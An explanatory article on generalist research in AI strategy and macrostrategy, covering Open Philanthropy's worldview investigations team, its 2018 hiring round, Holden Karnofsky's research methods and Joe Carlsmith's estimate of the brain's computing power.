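# Generalist researchers in AI strategy, worldview investigation and macrostrategy

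## What a generalist researcher in AI strategy does, and who employs them

A generalist researcher answers questions by drawing on several disciplines, without being a specialist in most of them. Since the mid-2000s, a few research institutes and charitable foundations have employed generalists to study humanity's long-term future, and much of their work now concerns AI. They ask when and how quickly AI might transform the economy, and how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Their reports are usually meant to help someone decide where to put money or effort. The reports tend to be long and to appear on an employer's website instead of in a journal.

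One such decision is whether a foundation should spend more on reducing risks from AI than on preventing malaria. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds both. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The largest grant in its history, made with the charity evaluator GiveWell, provides $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

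The malaria half of the comparison is easier because epidemiologists have run trials of bed nets, which let an analyst estimate how many deaths a given sum prevents. Suppose nets save one life for every $5,000. Then $100 million saves 20,000 people. Spending the same sum on AI risk does equally well, counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 400,000 (20,000 divided by 8 billion). No trial could detect such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened.

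A researcher therefore has to build the estimate from parts that belong to different fields. Neuroscience informs estimates of how much computation a machine might need to match a human brain, and machine learning informs estimates of how much more it might take to train one. Economists study whether AI would speed up research and growth. Philosophers and machine learning researchers can both help assess whether a capable system would seek power against its makers' wishes. Ethics matters too, because the one-in-400,000 threshold falls much further if people not yet born also count. Someone then has to turn all of this into probabilities, which is a forecaster's skill, and notice where assumptions in different parts contradict each other.

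### Some basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on the AI's effects and leaves open how it works or which tests it can pass. Looser terms cause confusion. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of the best-known forecasts in this field, gives an example in *It's Crunch Time*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The moderator of a panel in New York asked whether artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight hands went up, but eight of the ten panellists also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them on the tension between these views, they switched to a much weaker definition of the term.

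In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some milestone. Two points on such a distribution might be a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. Summarizing this as "AI will arrive in 2060" would leave out the chance that it arrives much earlier, which may matter most to a funder deciding what to do this year.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Researchers measure computation in FLOP and its speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Forecasters use total FLOP to describe how much computation it takes to train a model, and FLOP/s to describe the speed of a chip or, more speculatively, a brain.

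### Three overlapping kinds of research

Worldview investigation examines and documents the debatable beliefs that a funder's priorities rest on. The phrase comes from Open Philanthropy. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the example of the belief that transformative AI had a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving by 2036. If that belief is false, a large part of the case for the foundation's AI spending weakens.

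Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale issues matter most for humanity's long-run future, and in what order to tackle them. Examples in *Macrostrategy research*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, include work on how an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) might play out, how to govern resources in space, and what a good future would contain.

AI strategy is narrower and studies how AI development may unfold and what governments, companies and funders should do about it. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), defines strategy research in general as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". The group divides the work into four components: mapping the available actions and their possible consequences, combining actions into strategies,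 modelling what each strategy would cause, and choosing among them. The group's biosecurity example shows why the second component matters. A funder could pay for doctorates, recruit senior researchers or introduce experts to policymakers, and the value of each depends on whether the others happen and in what order.

Worldview investigation is defined by the client's need, macrostrategy by the breadth of the question, and AI strategy by its subject, so the three categories overlap. A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can fall under all of them. A comparison of the moral importance of chickens and people is a worldview investigation for a funder that supports both animal and human causes, but has nothing to do with AI strategy. 80,000 Hours says there is "no single agreed term" for what it calls macrostrategy, notes a large overlap with what used to be called "global priorities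 research", and warns job-seekers that many employers in the field do not use the word "macrostrategy".

### The institutions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005, and for most of two decades it was the best-known centre for this kind of work. Toby Ord, a philosopher there, wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. The office of the UN Secretary-General then invited him to advise it, and he contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation. 80,000 Hours cites this as evidence that policymakers sometimes listen, though it is hard to tell how much he changed the report. The institute closed in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic centre at Oxford for philosophers and economists, published a research agenda that year and has since closed too.

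Open Philanthropy came to the work as a grantmaker with a budget to divide. In 2018 it recommended well over $100 million in grants across its main areas, which ranged from AI risk to criminal justice reform, and about $70 million more for GiveWell's top charities and related grants. Karnofsky reported that staff spent part of that year considering how far to expand giving to causes with near-term benefits, and how much to hold in reserve for work on the long-term future. They decided to err towards holding money back until they had more confidence in their priorities.

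The worldview investigations function, which Karnofsky announced for 2019 and which Nick Beckstead would lead, was meant to supply some of that confidence. Its staff would identify the debatable views that drove the foundation's choice of causes, examine the arguments on each side, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. Karnofsky said the foundation would see it as a major benefit if it changed its own views as a result. By 2020 he hoped only for fairly thorough write-ups, which might stay internal, on one or two key beliefs.

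Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined at the start of 2019 and later led the team. He recalls in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow the foundation's views on AI without trusting its staff or advisers, and then either accept those views or show where they went wrong. The model was GiveWell's public analysis of charities that distribute bed nets. Most readers would never work through such a document, but they could spot-check it, and the team thought the possibility of being checked would keep its own reasoning honest.

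An early summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and Carlsmith sorts the team's work under those four headings. Under "soon" he lists Cotra's forecast from biological anchors, his own report on the brain's computing power, and Tom Davidson's report estimating timelines from very general starting assumptions. Davidson also wrote the main report on "fast", or how quickly AI would go from useful to overwhelming. "Big" covers Davidson's and David Roodman's studies of economic growth, and "bad" includes Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI and Cotra's on AI takeover. A few people wrote nearly all of this work, and Davidson contributed under every heading.

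Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works largely through other organisations, has its own Worldview Investigations team, whose work 80,000 Hours describes as not primarily about AI. The team does study AI through philosophy of mind, however. Rethink Priorities reports that in 2025 the team built a model that combines rival theories of consciousness to assess whether AI systems might matter morally, and estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050.

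Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit funded by private donors, is the employer that comes closest to pure AI macrostrategy. Its *About us* page listed 14 staff in November 2026, nine of them in research posts, including Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill. Forethought is separate from the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill announced in 2018 and which, according to the EA Forum's entry *Forethought Foundation*, shut down in 2024.

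### What became of the Open Philanthropy team

Coefficient Giving no longer has a dedicated worldview investigations team. David Bernard, a member of its staff, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the team wound down in the second half of 2025 because its members left for other jobs, not because management decided to close it. Bernard himself led another team, which was meant to compare priorities within global catastrophic risks, the part of the foundation that covers AI and pandemics. By his account, that team never found steady demand for its work, because the grantmakers it served had wide remits and knew their fields and the people in them better than it did, and the foundation closed it. He says the same arrangement works better in global health, where digging into a new literature and building a quantitative model is more useful. He also says that little dedicated research capacity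 remains on the catastrophic-risk side, although grantmaking there involves a good deal of research.

Cotra and Davidson, who wrote the main reports, have kept working on AI. Cotra first moved into grantmaking and led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024. She now works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, where she studies how humans might lose control of advanced AI, as Patel notes in *Ajeya Cotra* (2026). She still referred to her colleagues there in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026). Davidson, who has a degree in physics and philosophy, worked as a data scientist at a startup, then at Open Philanthropy and the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to his profile at MATS, a research fellowship programme. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought.

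Karnofsky, whose "Most Important Century" essays summarised and extended much of the team's research, left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Open Philanthropy, *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). By August 2025 he was a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic, according to the biography published with Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025). There he led development of version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

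Carlsmith went to Anthropic too. He left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 and, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* profile, works on the constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. He worried openly that the company's culture could shift his views and that a salary or shares could bias them. He also agreed to seek Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there, though he may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. These concerns don't apply to the reports he wrote before 2025, but they complicate the original idea of research that a distrustful outsider could check, because two of its leading figures now work inside a company whose technology they had been assessing and rely partly on information that outsiders cannot see.

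### The job market in late 2026

80,000 Hours guesses that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, and nine researchers at Forethought would be a fair share of them. It lists eleven organisations where someone might do this work, but macrostrategy is a sideline at several of them. Redwood Research, for instance, mainly studies how to control and align AI systems, and Longview Philanthropy makes grants. The list also includes the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, ACS Research, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and a new AI strategy team at Rethink Priorities that had published nothing when the list was compiled. Coefficient Giving is included chiefly for a special projects team concerned with short timelines.

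80,000 Hours recommends this career to people who suit it, and Open Philanthropy was among its funders in 2018, so it may be too optimistic about the field's influence. But it acknowledges several drawbacks. There are few vacancies, and employers are very selective. The AI systems and political conditions under study often do not exist yet, so a researcher may work for years without learning whether a conclusion was right. Decision makers can find the results too abstract to use, and a researcher has less access to policy circles than a specialist in AI governance and less influence over the technology than a safety researcher at a large AI company. Some of the questions might also be easier to answer later, with more evidence and better AI tools. 80,000 Hours replies to this last point that nobody knows which risks will turn out to be urgent, and that a few people should look ahead while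 most work on known dangers.

Universities require a doctorate, but 80,000 Hours knows of no essential qualification elsewhere and describes employers as "non-credentialist". These employers look for people who can identify important questions, reach reasonable judgements on badly defined problems, write clearly and work for long stretches without guidance. Work on AI topics requires a strong understanding of AI, while skill in quantitative analysis or forecasting helps but is not always essential. A research fellowship, time at a think tank or a good blog can all count as evidence of ability. As a first test, 80,000 Hours suggests spending 10 or 20 hours on a single research question. Employers also find these abilities hard to assess, since a degree is weak evidence of most of them. Open Philanthropy spent most of 2018 recruiting generalists and hired five.

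## How Open Philanthropy chose its generalists and how they worked

The foundation advertised for "generalist" research analysts in February 2018. The posts were junior, and it expected to spend the first few months mostly on training. In an online question-and-answer session that March, someone asked how one job could include reviews of epidemiological research, philosophical work on population ethics and follow-up on organisations that had received grants. Karnofsky, in *Hi, I’m Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, replied that it did include all three. In each case the analyst talks to people who know the subject, assesses the evidence and gives a well-calibrated answer to a question that someone has to act on. (Analysts are well calibrated if, for example, the events they rate 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

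### The 2018 hiring round

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the recruitment, wrote in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019) that the process consisted of a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial in person. The tests began with two timed questions. Applicants who got further wrote up notes of a conversation and then, after a call with staff, drafted an internal write-up of a possible grant. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for the two longer exercises so that more people could make time for them.

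One applicant who reached the later interview counted 18 to 22 hours of work and $1,100 in fees, in a comment on the essay *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good.) Open Philanthropy rejected the essay's pseudonymous writer after the conversation exercise, even though the writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

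According to the commenter, many hundreds of people applied. Muehlhauser writes that more than a hundred had very strong résumés and seemed to share the foundation's aims, and he singles out 58 as the best performers on the work tests. The foundation invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part from September 2018. It hired four of them, plus one applicant who did so well on the tests that the foundation skipped the trial. Fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew, and Muehlhauser suggests that the heavy demands may have driven away fewer good candidates than he had feared. But the withdrawal figure leaves out anyone who saw the demands and never applied.

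Trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with housing, and those who got no offer received three months' severance pay. Nearly all trialists worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of the foundation's farm animal welfare programme. Each also had at least one project closer to their own likely specialism. Between projects, they attended seminars and a forecasting workshop from Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of forecasting tournaments.

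Even with all this evidence, the assessors usually couldn't tell who suited the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could reduce this to much less than four to six weeks for most late-stage candidates. Much of the work was new to the foundation. It wanted analysts to evaluate its past grants and examine the premises behind its choice of causes, but it had no finished example of either to show them and was still working out what these functions should look like. Trialists were unsure how the staff would judge their projects, and they found the programme more stressful than the staff had realised. A weak first draft might therefore mean that the candidate reasoned badly, or only that nobody had explained what a good draft would contain.

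Some of the remote tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser considered these fairer and more reliable, but less similar to the job. The new grant exercise was more like the job, but he thought people might have done well on it partly because they already knew particular ideas. An able economist who had never read the foundation's blog could have scored lower than a regular reader. Muehlhauser had expected this problem but had no time to develop a better test.

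### Recruiting through existing networks

The large majority of the strongest candidates came from circles that already knew the foundation. The last column of the table counts people who Muehlhauser thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement from staff.

| Group | People | Reached the advertisement through several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
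|---|---|---|---|
| Best results on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | at least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | at least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came through cold outreach, although Open Philanthropy had emailed university departments and tried particularly hard to reach people from underrepresented backgrounds. One of its main advertisements was an interview with Karnofsky on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin and Harris (2018) disclosed in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* that 80,000 Hours' largest funder was Good Ventures, the foundation whose money Open Philanthropy helped to give away. Karnofsky told prospective applicants that getting to know people in effective altruism would improve their chances of a useful referral.

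Staff graded the work tests without knowing whose answers they were reading. This stops graders from favouring friends, but it doesn't change who applies or correct for a test that gives an advantage to people familiar with certain ideas.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Muehlhauser doesn't give the equivalent figure for the whole applicant pool. People from these networks may have outperformed the others, or they may have made up most of the applicants. They are more likely than a random economist or neuroscientist to accept that a foundation should compare causes by expected impact and take the far future seriously, though hearing about a job from several friends and podcasts doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of AI. As Karnofsky announced, the foundation then made worldview investigations a major priority for its new analysts, so it was asking people who probably shared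 many of its starting assumptions to test its most important beliefs. I expect such a group to be better at finding errors in an argument than at questioning whether it was worth making.

The recruits' backgrounds were more varied than their networks. In *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, Michael Levine (2019) introduced four research analysts who had started in September 2018, the month the trial began. He does not say which of them came through the advertised round. Three had studied philosophy. Of these, Joe Carlsmith had been a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bastian Stern had analysed European shares for J.P. Morgan, and Jacob Trefethen had co-founded a video app that Snapchat bought. The fourth, Kathleen Finlinson, came from a doctoral programme in applied mathematics and had a first degree in piano performance. Finlinson began by collecting historical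 prices of computing hardware to compare with progress in AI, while Stern investigated whether interstellar colonisation was feasible. Carlsmith was studying how fast frontier AI might improve, using evidence from growth economics, evolutionary biology and the history of AI.

The foundation did not advertise its next round publicly, and it planned to try out far fewer people at a time. In 2025, *Open Phil’s Global Aid Policy Team is Hiring a Program Associate!* told applicants that prior connections had little influence on the foundation's decisions. In 2018, however, personal networks mattered mostly before the foundation made any decisions, when people were finding out about the job and wondering whether to apply.

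### Minimal-trust investigation

The new analysts had few training materials, but Karnofsky later described his way of working in a series of essays. The essays include tips from colleagues, including Cotra, and show what he encouraged as a manager, though not how closely each analyst followed his approach.

The most demanding practice is what Karnofsky (2021) calls a minimal-trust investigation. The investigator stops relying on other people's judgement about a claim and studies the case for and against it, ideally well enough to keep up with experts on that narrow point. Karnofsky's main example is GiveWell's early work on insecticide-treated bed nets. The usual case for nets rests on randomised trials, and a respected review of those trials found that nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

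Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials it covered. In some trials, researchers visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which modern charities do not do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now distribute. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then. GiveWell therefore had to look separately at how people used nets, how common malaria still was and how far resistance had spread.

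Some supporters told GiveWell that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. When GiveWell's staff traced the data, they found at least one case in which the malaria figures were model estimates calculated by assuming that nets reduce malaria. Karnofsky still thought the case for nets held up fairly well. He guessed that people used them properly 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, but he remained worried about insecticide resistance.

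Deep investigations take so long that Karnofsky says 99% of his beliefs still depend on trust. He uses the occasional investigation to decide whom to trust on everything else. After studying a small part of a subject closely, he looks for people who reason well about that part and gives more weight to their views on the rest. He acknowledges that this can go wrong, because an outsider may misunderstand the part he has studied and a real expert may not know it in detail. AI is among the fields where he would like to investigate more, by building a model himself to replicate an important experiment.

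### Learning by writing

In *Learning By Writing*, Karnofsky recommends starting an investigation by choosing a claim that might be true and would matter if it were. He reads one to three of the most prominent pieces on each side, then writes down a view and defends it, long before he feels qualified to have one. Next he lists the weaknesses in his case, reads about the most serious, and revises or reverses his position. He repeats this many times before showing anyone else a draft.

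His running example is the claim that human life has gradually and consistently improved. His first draft agreed with the claim because the best data, which covered the last few centuries, showed improvement, and the violence of hunter-gatherers suggested that earlier times fitted the same trend. He then noticed that all his charts came from books arguing for progress, that he had only skimmed the critics, and that violence was only one part of hunter-gatherers' lives. So he argued the opposite, that hunter-gatherers had better mental health and better relations between the sexes, and that farming had ruined both.

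Karnofsky now thinks both drafts were wrong. After several more rounds, he concluded that relations between the sexes before agriculture were probably bad, although the evidence was far from conclusive. Early violence was high, probably rose further after people took up farming, and later fell at some unknown point.

Karnofsky writes so early because a broad question breaks into more sub-questions than anyone can study. "Has life got better?" becomes a separate question for every measure of well-being and every period. Once he had written that many charts showed improvement in recent centuries, he could see that checking any one of them would hardly affect his conclusion, whereas evidence about hunter-gatherers could overturn it. The method is still slow and, by his account, unpleasant, and about half the time he ends up agreeing with conventional wisdom.

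### Deciding how deep to go

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky calls questions "wicked problems" when they have no clear goal and no clear sign that the work is finished. The researcher has to keep deciding how far to pursue each line of inquiry, and may change the question itself. He illustrates this with an episode from GiveWell's first year, which he reconstructs from memory.

GiveWell had invited 107 charities working to save lives in Africa to apply for grants, and 59 had responded. Karnofsky wanted to write that GiveWell's top charities were the ones with verifiable evidence of impact. That claim would be wrong if any of the 48 charities that had not responded had good evidence on its website, so he decided to check their websites. He got through six in the first hour. At that rate, the whole list would take eight hours.

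Then he reached a water charity that cited academic research on wells. He had to read the research to judge whether it counted as evidence, and other charities led him to papers on iron supplements and community health workers. Two weeks later he had covered only ten more charities, bringing his total to 16 of the 48. At that pace the list would take six weeks. He gave himself one more week to finish, and got 60% of the way through.

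Karnofsky could have kept reading. He had also tried a much weaker claim, that GiveWell had chosen arbitrarily among the charities that answered its emails, but it would have been little use to anyone. He later thought the better option was to reword the original claim so that it no longer depended on the other 48. GiveWell could recommend the best charities it had found by stated, imperfect criteria without showing that no better evidence existed elsewhere. It was worth spending an hour or two on the websites, since a quick look might have turned up an obvious rival, but not weeks on the literature on wells.

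In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky turns this experience into advice for people who are too conscientious. He recommends "laziness" about hard sub-questions, which means changing the thesis, or writing a few sentences with the current best guess and listing the question for further investigation. At GiveWell he would ask colleagues whether they would rather do that or spend another 100 hours on the question. "Impatience" means interrupting oneself to ask whether a line of reading still matters, and recalculating the finishing date from the pace so far. "Hubris" means confidence that one has something useful to say even after the original thesis has collapsed. "Self-preservation" means dropping or changing an impossible task instead of overworking to attempt it.

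Open Philanthropy's management suited this approach. Analysts worked mostly alone but met their managers about once a week, and many logged their hours so that a manager could suggest what to pursue and what to skip. In 2018, a staff member answering questions alongside Karnofsky said that the foundation's researchers, unlike academics, cut corners when they did not expect the extra work to change their conclusion. This judgement is difficult because they must make it before doing the work.

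Karnofsky's rough test of whether a report is rigorous enough is how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is well off, or much less robust than the writer claims. He thought that by the time donors started to find GiveWell's answers satisfying, a reasonably clever critic with little knowledge of the subject would have needed about ten hours. He guessed that later even the best-placed critic would have needed more than 100. The test works less well for long-range forecasts. A critic may struggle to refute a forecast about 2060 because the reasoning is good, or because hardly any evidence bears on it. If there is hardly any evidence, the critic can only object that the writer is too confident.

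He also warns that most people need the opposite advice. Unless a researcher is open-minded and willing to study the best arguments on both sides, these habits become an excuse for publishing a belief with a few citations attached.

### Reasoning transparency

A researcher who skips this much should tell readers what he skipped. Open Philanthropy calls this reasoning transparency, and Muehlhauser wrote its guide to the practice in December 2017. He wanted readers to be able to judge how much a document should change their minds. His main recommendations are to open with a summary that links to the fuller arguments, identify the most important considerations, and state how confident the writer is in each major claim and what supports it.

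The support might be a careful reading of studies the writer feels qualified to judge, a quick skim of studies he doesn't, an expert's opinion, or a vague impression. Academic papers rarely distinguish between these, and a citation looks the same whether the author spent a week on the source or read only its abstract. The examples below all come from Muehlhauser's guide.

| Claim | Stated confidence | Stated basis |
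|---|---|---|
| A solar storm as severe as that of 1859 will occur in a given decade | 0.70%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 11.6% | A statistical model by Roodman |
| A search missed fewer than five substantial reviews of insomnia treatments | 70% | The writer's own search, which found about 70 reviews |
| Developing a better measure of sleep would cost $2–20 million | Possibly wrong by a factor of ten | Vague memories of conversations |
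| A movement sensor measures sleep about as well as a laboratory recording on at least two key variables | "Supposedly" | Summaries by other researchers; the writer had not checked the original studies |

Writers can state how much effort they made just as briefly. In one rapid review, the writer reported spending less than an hour, looking only at reviews from a single trusted organisation and running a few searches for articles that challenged them. Cotra later similarly warned that she had done little research on one parameter in her AI forecast.

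A writer can also state an estimate and their confidence in it separately. The foundation put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness", and no less than 1% "with high robustness". A reader who distrusted the reasoning behind the 10% could then ask whether a 1% chance would justify the spending.

This openness takes work and has limits. GiveWell's review of one bed-net charity had 125 endnotes, which Muehlhauser considers more than most analysts should attempt. Where a view depends on years of reading and private conversations, he allows the writer simply to say so. Readers then know that they cannot check the argument. A precise probability may also look more reliable than it is. When Muehlhauser published estimates of the chance that various animals are conscious, he said he had little reason to think his judgements on the subject were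 well calibrated.

### The risk of confirmation bias

Karnofsky forms a view after reading a handful of sources, mainly to find the next question, and expects that view to fail almost immediately. Forming a view this early seems to invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes, but he looks for the strongest points against his view and often argues the opposite side before anything has persuaded him to switch. He finds that comparing the best case he can make for each side gets him further than trying to be even-handed from the start. Reading more first would not necessarily prevent the bias, because people form impressions as they read, and a view is easier to criticise once it is written down.

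The example of human progress supports Karnofsky to some extent, since he abandoned both his initial view and its opposite. But he chose the example himself, and he does not claim to be as open to changing direction as he could be. He also writes both cases himself and decides when the opposing one has had a fair hearing. He seeks feedback only once he can no longer easily find faults in his own argument, first from people he knows, then from experts and the public. If those acquaintances share his assumptions, as many of Open Philanthropy's recruits probably did, they may miss the same objections he missed. He acknowledges in *The Wicked Problem Experience* that his unusual questions leave him without the peer reviewers and agreed standards of an academic field.

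Disclosing a bias helps readers allow for it but does not remove it. Muehlhauser began his study of animal consciousness with four assumptions about what consciousness is, and finished it more convinced of all four. He told readers that this might be because the arguments for them are stronger, or because he is about as prone to confirmation bias as everyone else, and asked them to keep his starting assumptions in mind.

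## Joe Carlsmith's reports on the brain's computing power and on power-seeking AI

Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, but one of his best-known reports for Open Philanthropy is about neuroscience and another is about the risk that AI systems take power from humans. He used outside expertise differently in the two. Neuroscientists could tell him how often a neuron fires or how many connections it has, so he interviewed them while estimating the brain's computing power. No discipline studies whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070, so for that report he set out an argument and put his own probability on each step. Open Philanthropy then asked other people for their probabilities.

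### Estimating the brain's computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. This need not be the smallest number that would work. He compares the project to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge that exists. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use half as many. The foundation wanted the estimate partly as an input to Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation and later a co-founder of Anthropic, though Carlsmith's conclusions are his own.

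Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to each other across junctions called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If nothing else about the event matters, a computer can model it with one addition, or one FLOP.

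| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s (the three rows multiplied) | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, in case one addition is too crude. One published estimate is that it takes 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith adds a margin for anything else he may have missed.

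Carlsmith assumed a lower firing rate than many of his interviewees, who tended to assume 1 to 10 spikes per second. One published calculation found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings may also overstate the average rate by picking up the most active cells and missing the quiet ones. If 10 spikes per second is right, the top of his compute range rises to 10^18 FLOP/s.

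The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, this takes 10^13 FLOP/s with a very crude model and 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. Learning, which changes the strength of synapses over time, might need anything from less than 10^13 to 10^17. Strictly, the three parts should be added, which would triple the total, but Carlsmith thinks the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter. He says he started from one FLOP per spike and then checked how many complications a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover, so the similarity of the three ranges isn't independent confirmation.

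The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a computer doesn't have to do anything at a synapse until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the lowest estimate would then rise to match the highest one in the table.

Carlsmith also considered three other methods:

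- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work machines can already do and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the work of the retina, and from this got 10^14 for the whole brain. But the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and some recent neural-network models of its cells need far more computation. Carlsmith gives this method less weight. He treats estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.
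- The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an earlier calculation by the researcher Anders Sandberg put the most it could pay for at roughly 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. This is a ceiling on what the brain could be doing, and a long way above what Carlsmith thinks it needs.
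- The communication method starts from how much information passes between neurons. AI Impacts, a research group, combined an estimate of this traffic with the ratio of communication to calculation in a few computers, and arrived at about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not vetted this figure and discusses the method only briefly.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. In powers of ten, 10^15 is the middle of his main range. Ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, which together cost about $100,000 in 2020, had roughly that speed, but a machine as capable as a person would also need enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts. Someone would have to create the software too, and training an AI system takes far more computation than running it.

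### What the neuroscientists said

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He thanks 25 people in neuroscience and eight in other fields by name, and six more unnamed neuroscientists commented on a later draft. With the experts' approval, he published notes from many of the conversations. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, for example, covers exchanges with a researcher at OpenAI between autumn 2019 and spring 2020. Readers can use the notes to check whether Carlsmith represented an expert fairly.

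The experts disagreed about how much of the brain's detail a model could leave out. Anthony Zador thought it could ignore how a synapse's effect changes over time, and doubted that neuroscience had overlooked major components of the brain. Markus Meister suggested that the brain uses many neurons to represent a single quantity because each one is unreliable, a problem that silicon doesn't have. But Eric Jonas said that processing in dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as a simple model. He also thought researchers were too quick to believe that the brain works like whatever is popular in machine learning. Eve Marder pointed out that nobody can say which details of a circuit matter without knowing what the circuit does, which is unknown for most of the brain.

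Some evidence supported Jonas's concern. One group had trained a seven-layer neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimates that running this network takes around 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that would be 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times his central figure. But the result doesn't prove that a network using less computation would fail.

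Carlsmith also gives a reason to think the mechanistic method could overestimate the brain's computing power. Suppose someone who didn't understand a V100 chip applied the method to it and allowed one FLOP per transistor for each tick of its clock. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 ticks per second, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could be a similar mistake if the brain's useful work happens at the level of whole groups of neurons. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time.

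Carlsmith weighed these disagreements himself rather than counting opinions, and describes his conclusions as his "own subjective synthesis" of the evidence. He noticed that some experts assumed a simple model until shown that it needed more detail, while others assumed the brain's full complexity mattered until shown that some of it could be left out. Either side could win by putting the burden of proof on the other. Carlsmith thought this might be a reasonable way to do neuroscience, but that a funder has to bet on how the science will eventually turn out. For mechanisms he had studied only briefly, such as direct electrical connections between neurons, he followed the field's habit of treating them as secondary, though he admitted that the habit might come from outdated assumptions or poor instruments.

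Some specialists were sympathetic to the range of 10^13 to 10^17 and others were more sceptical. Carlsmith warns that his interviewees were not a representative sample. Some were recommended by other interviewees or had ties to his professional circle, and he thought the selection probably favoured people inclined towards lower estimates. A better sample would not have settled the question, because the science is at an early stage. Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote they still could not simulate the worm's behaviour across a wide range of situations.

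### Six premises about power-seeking AI

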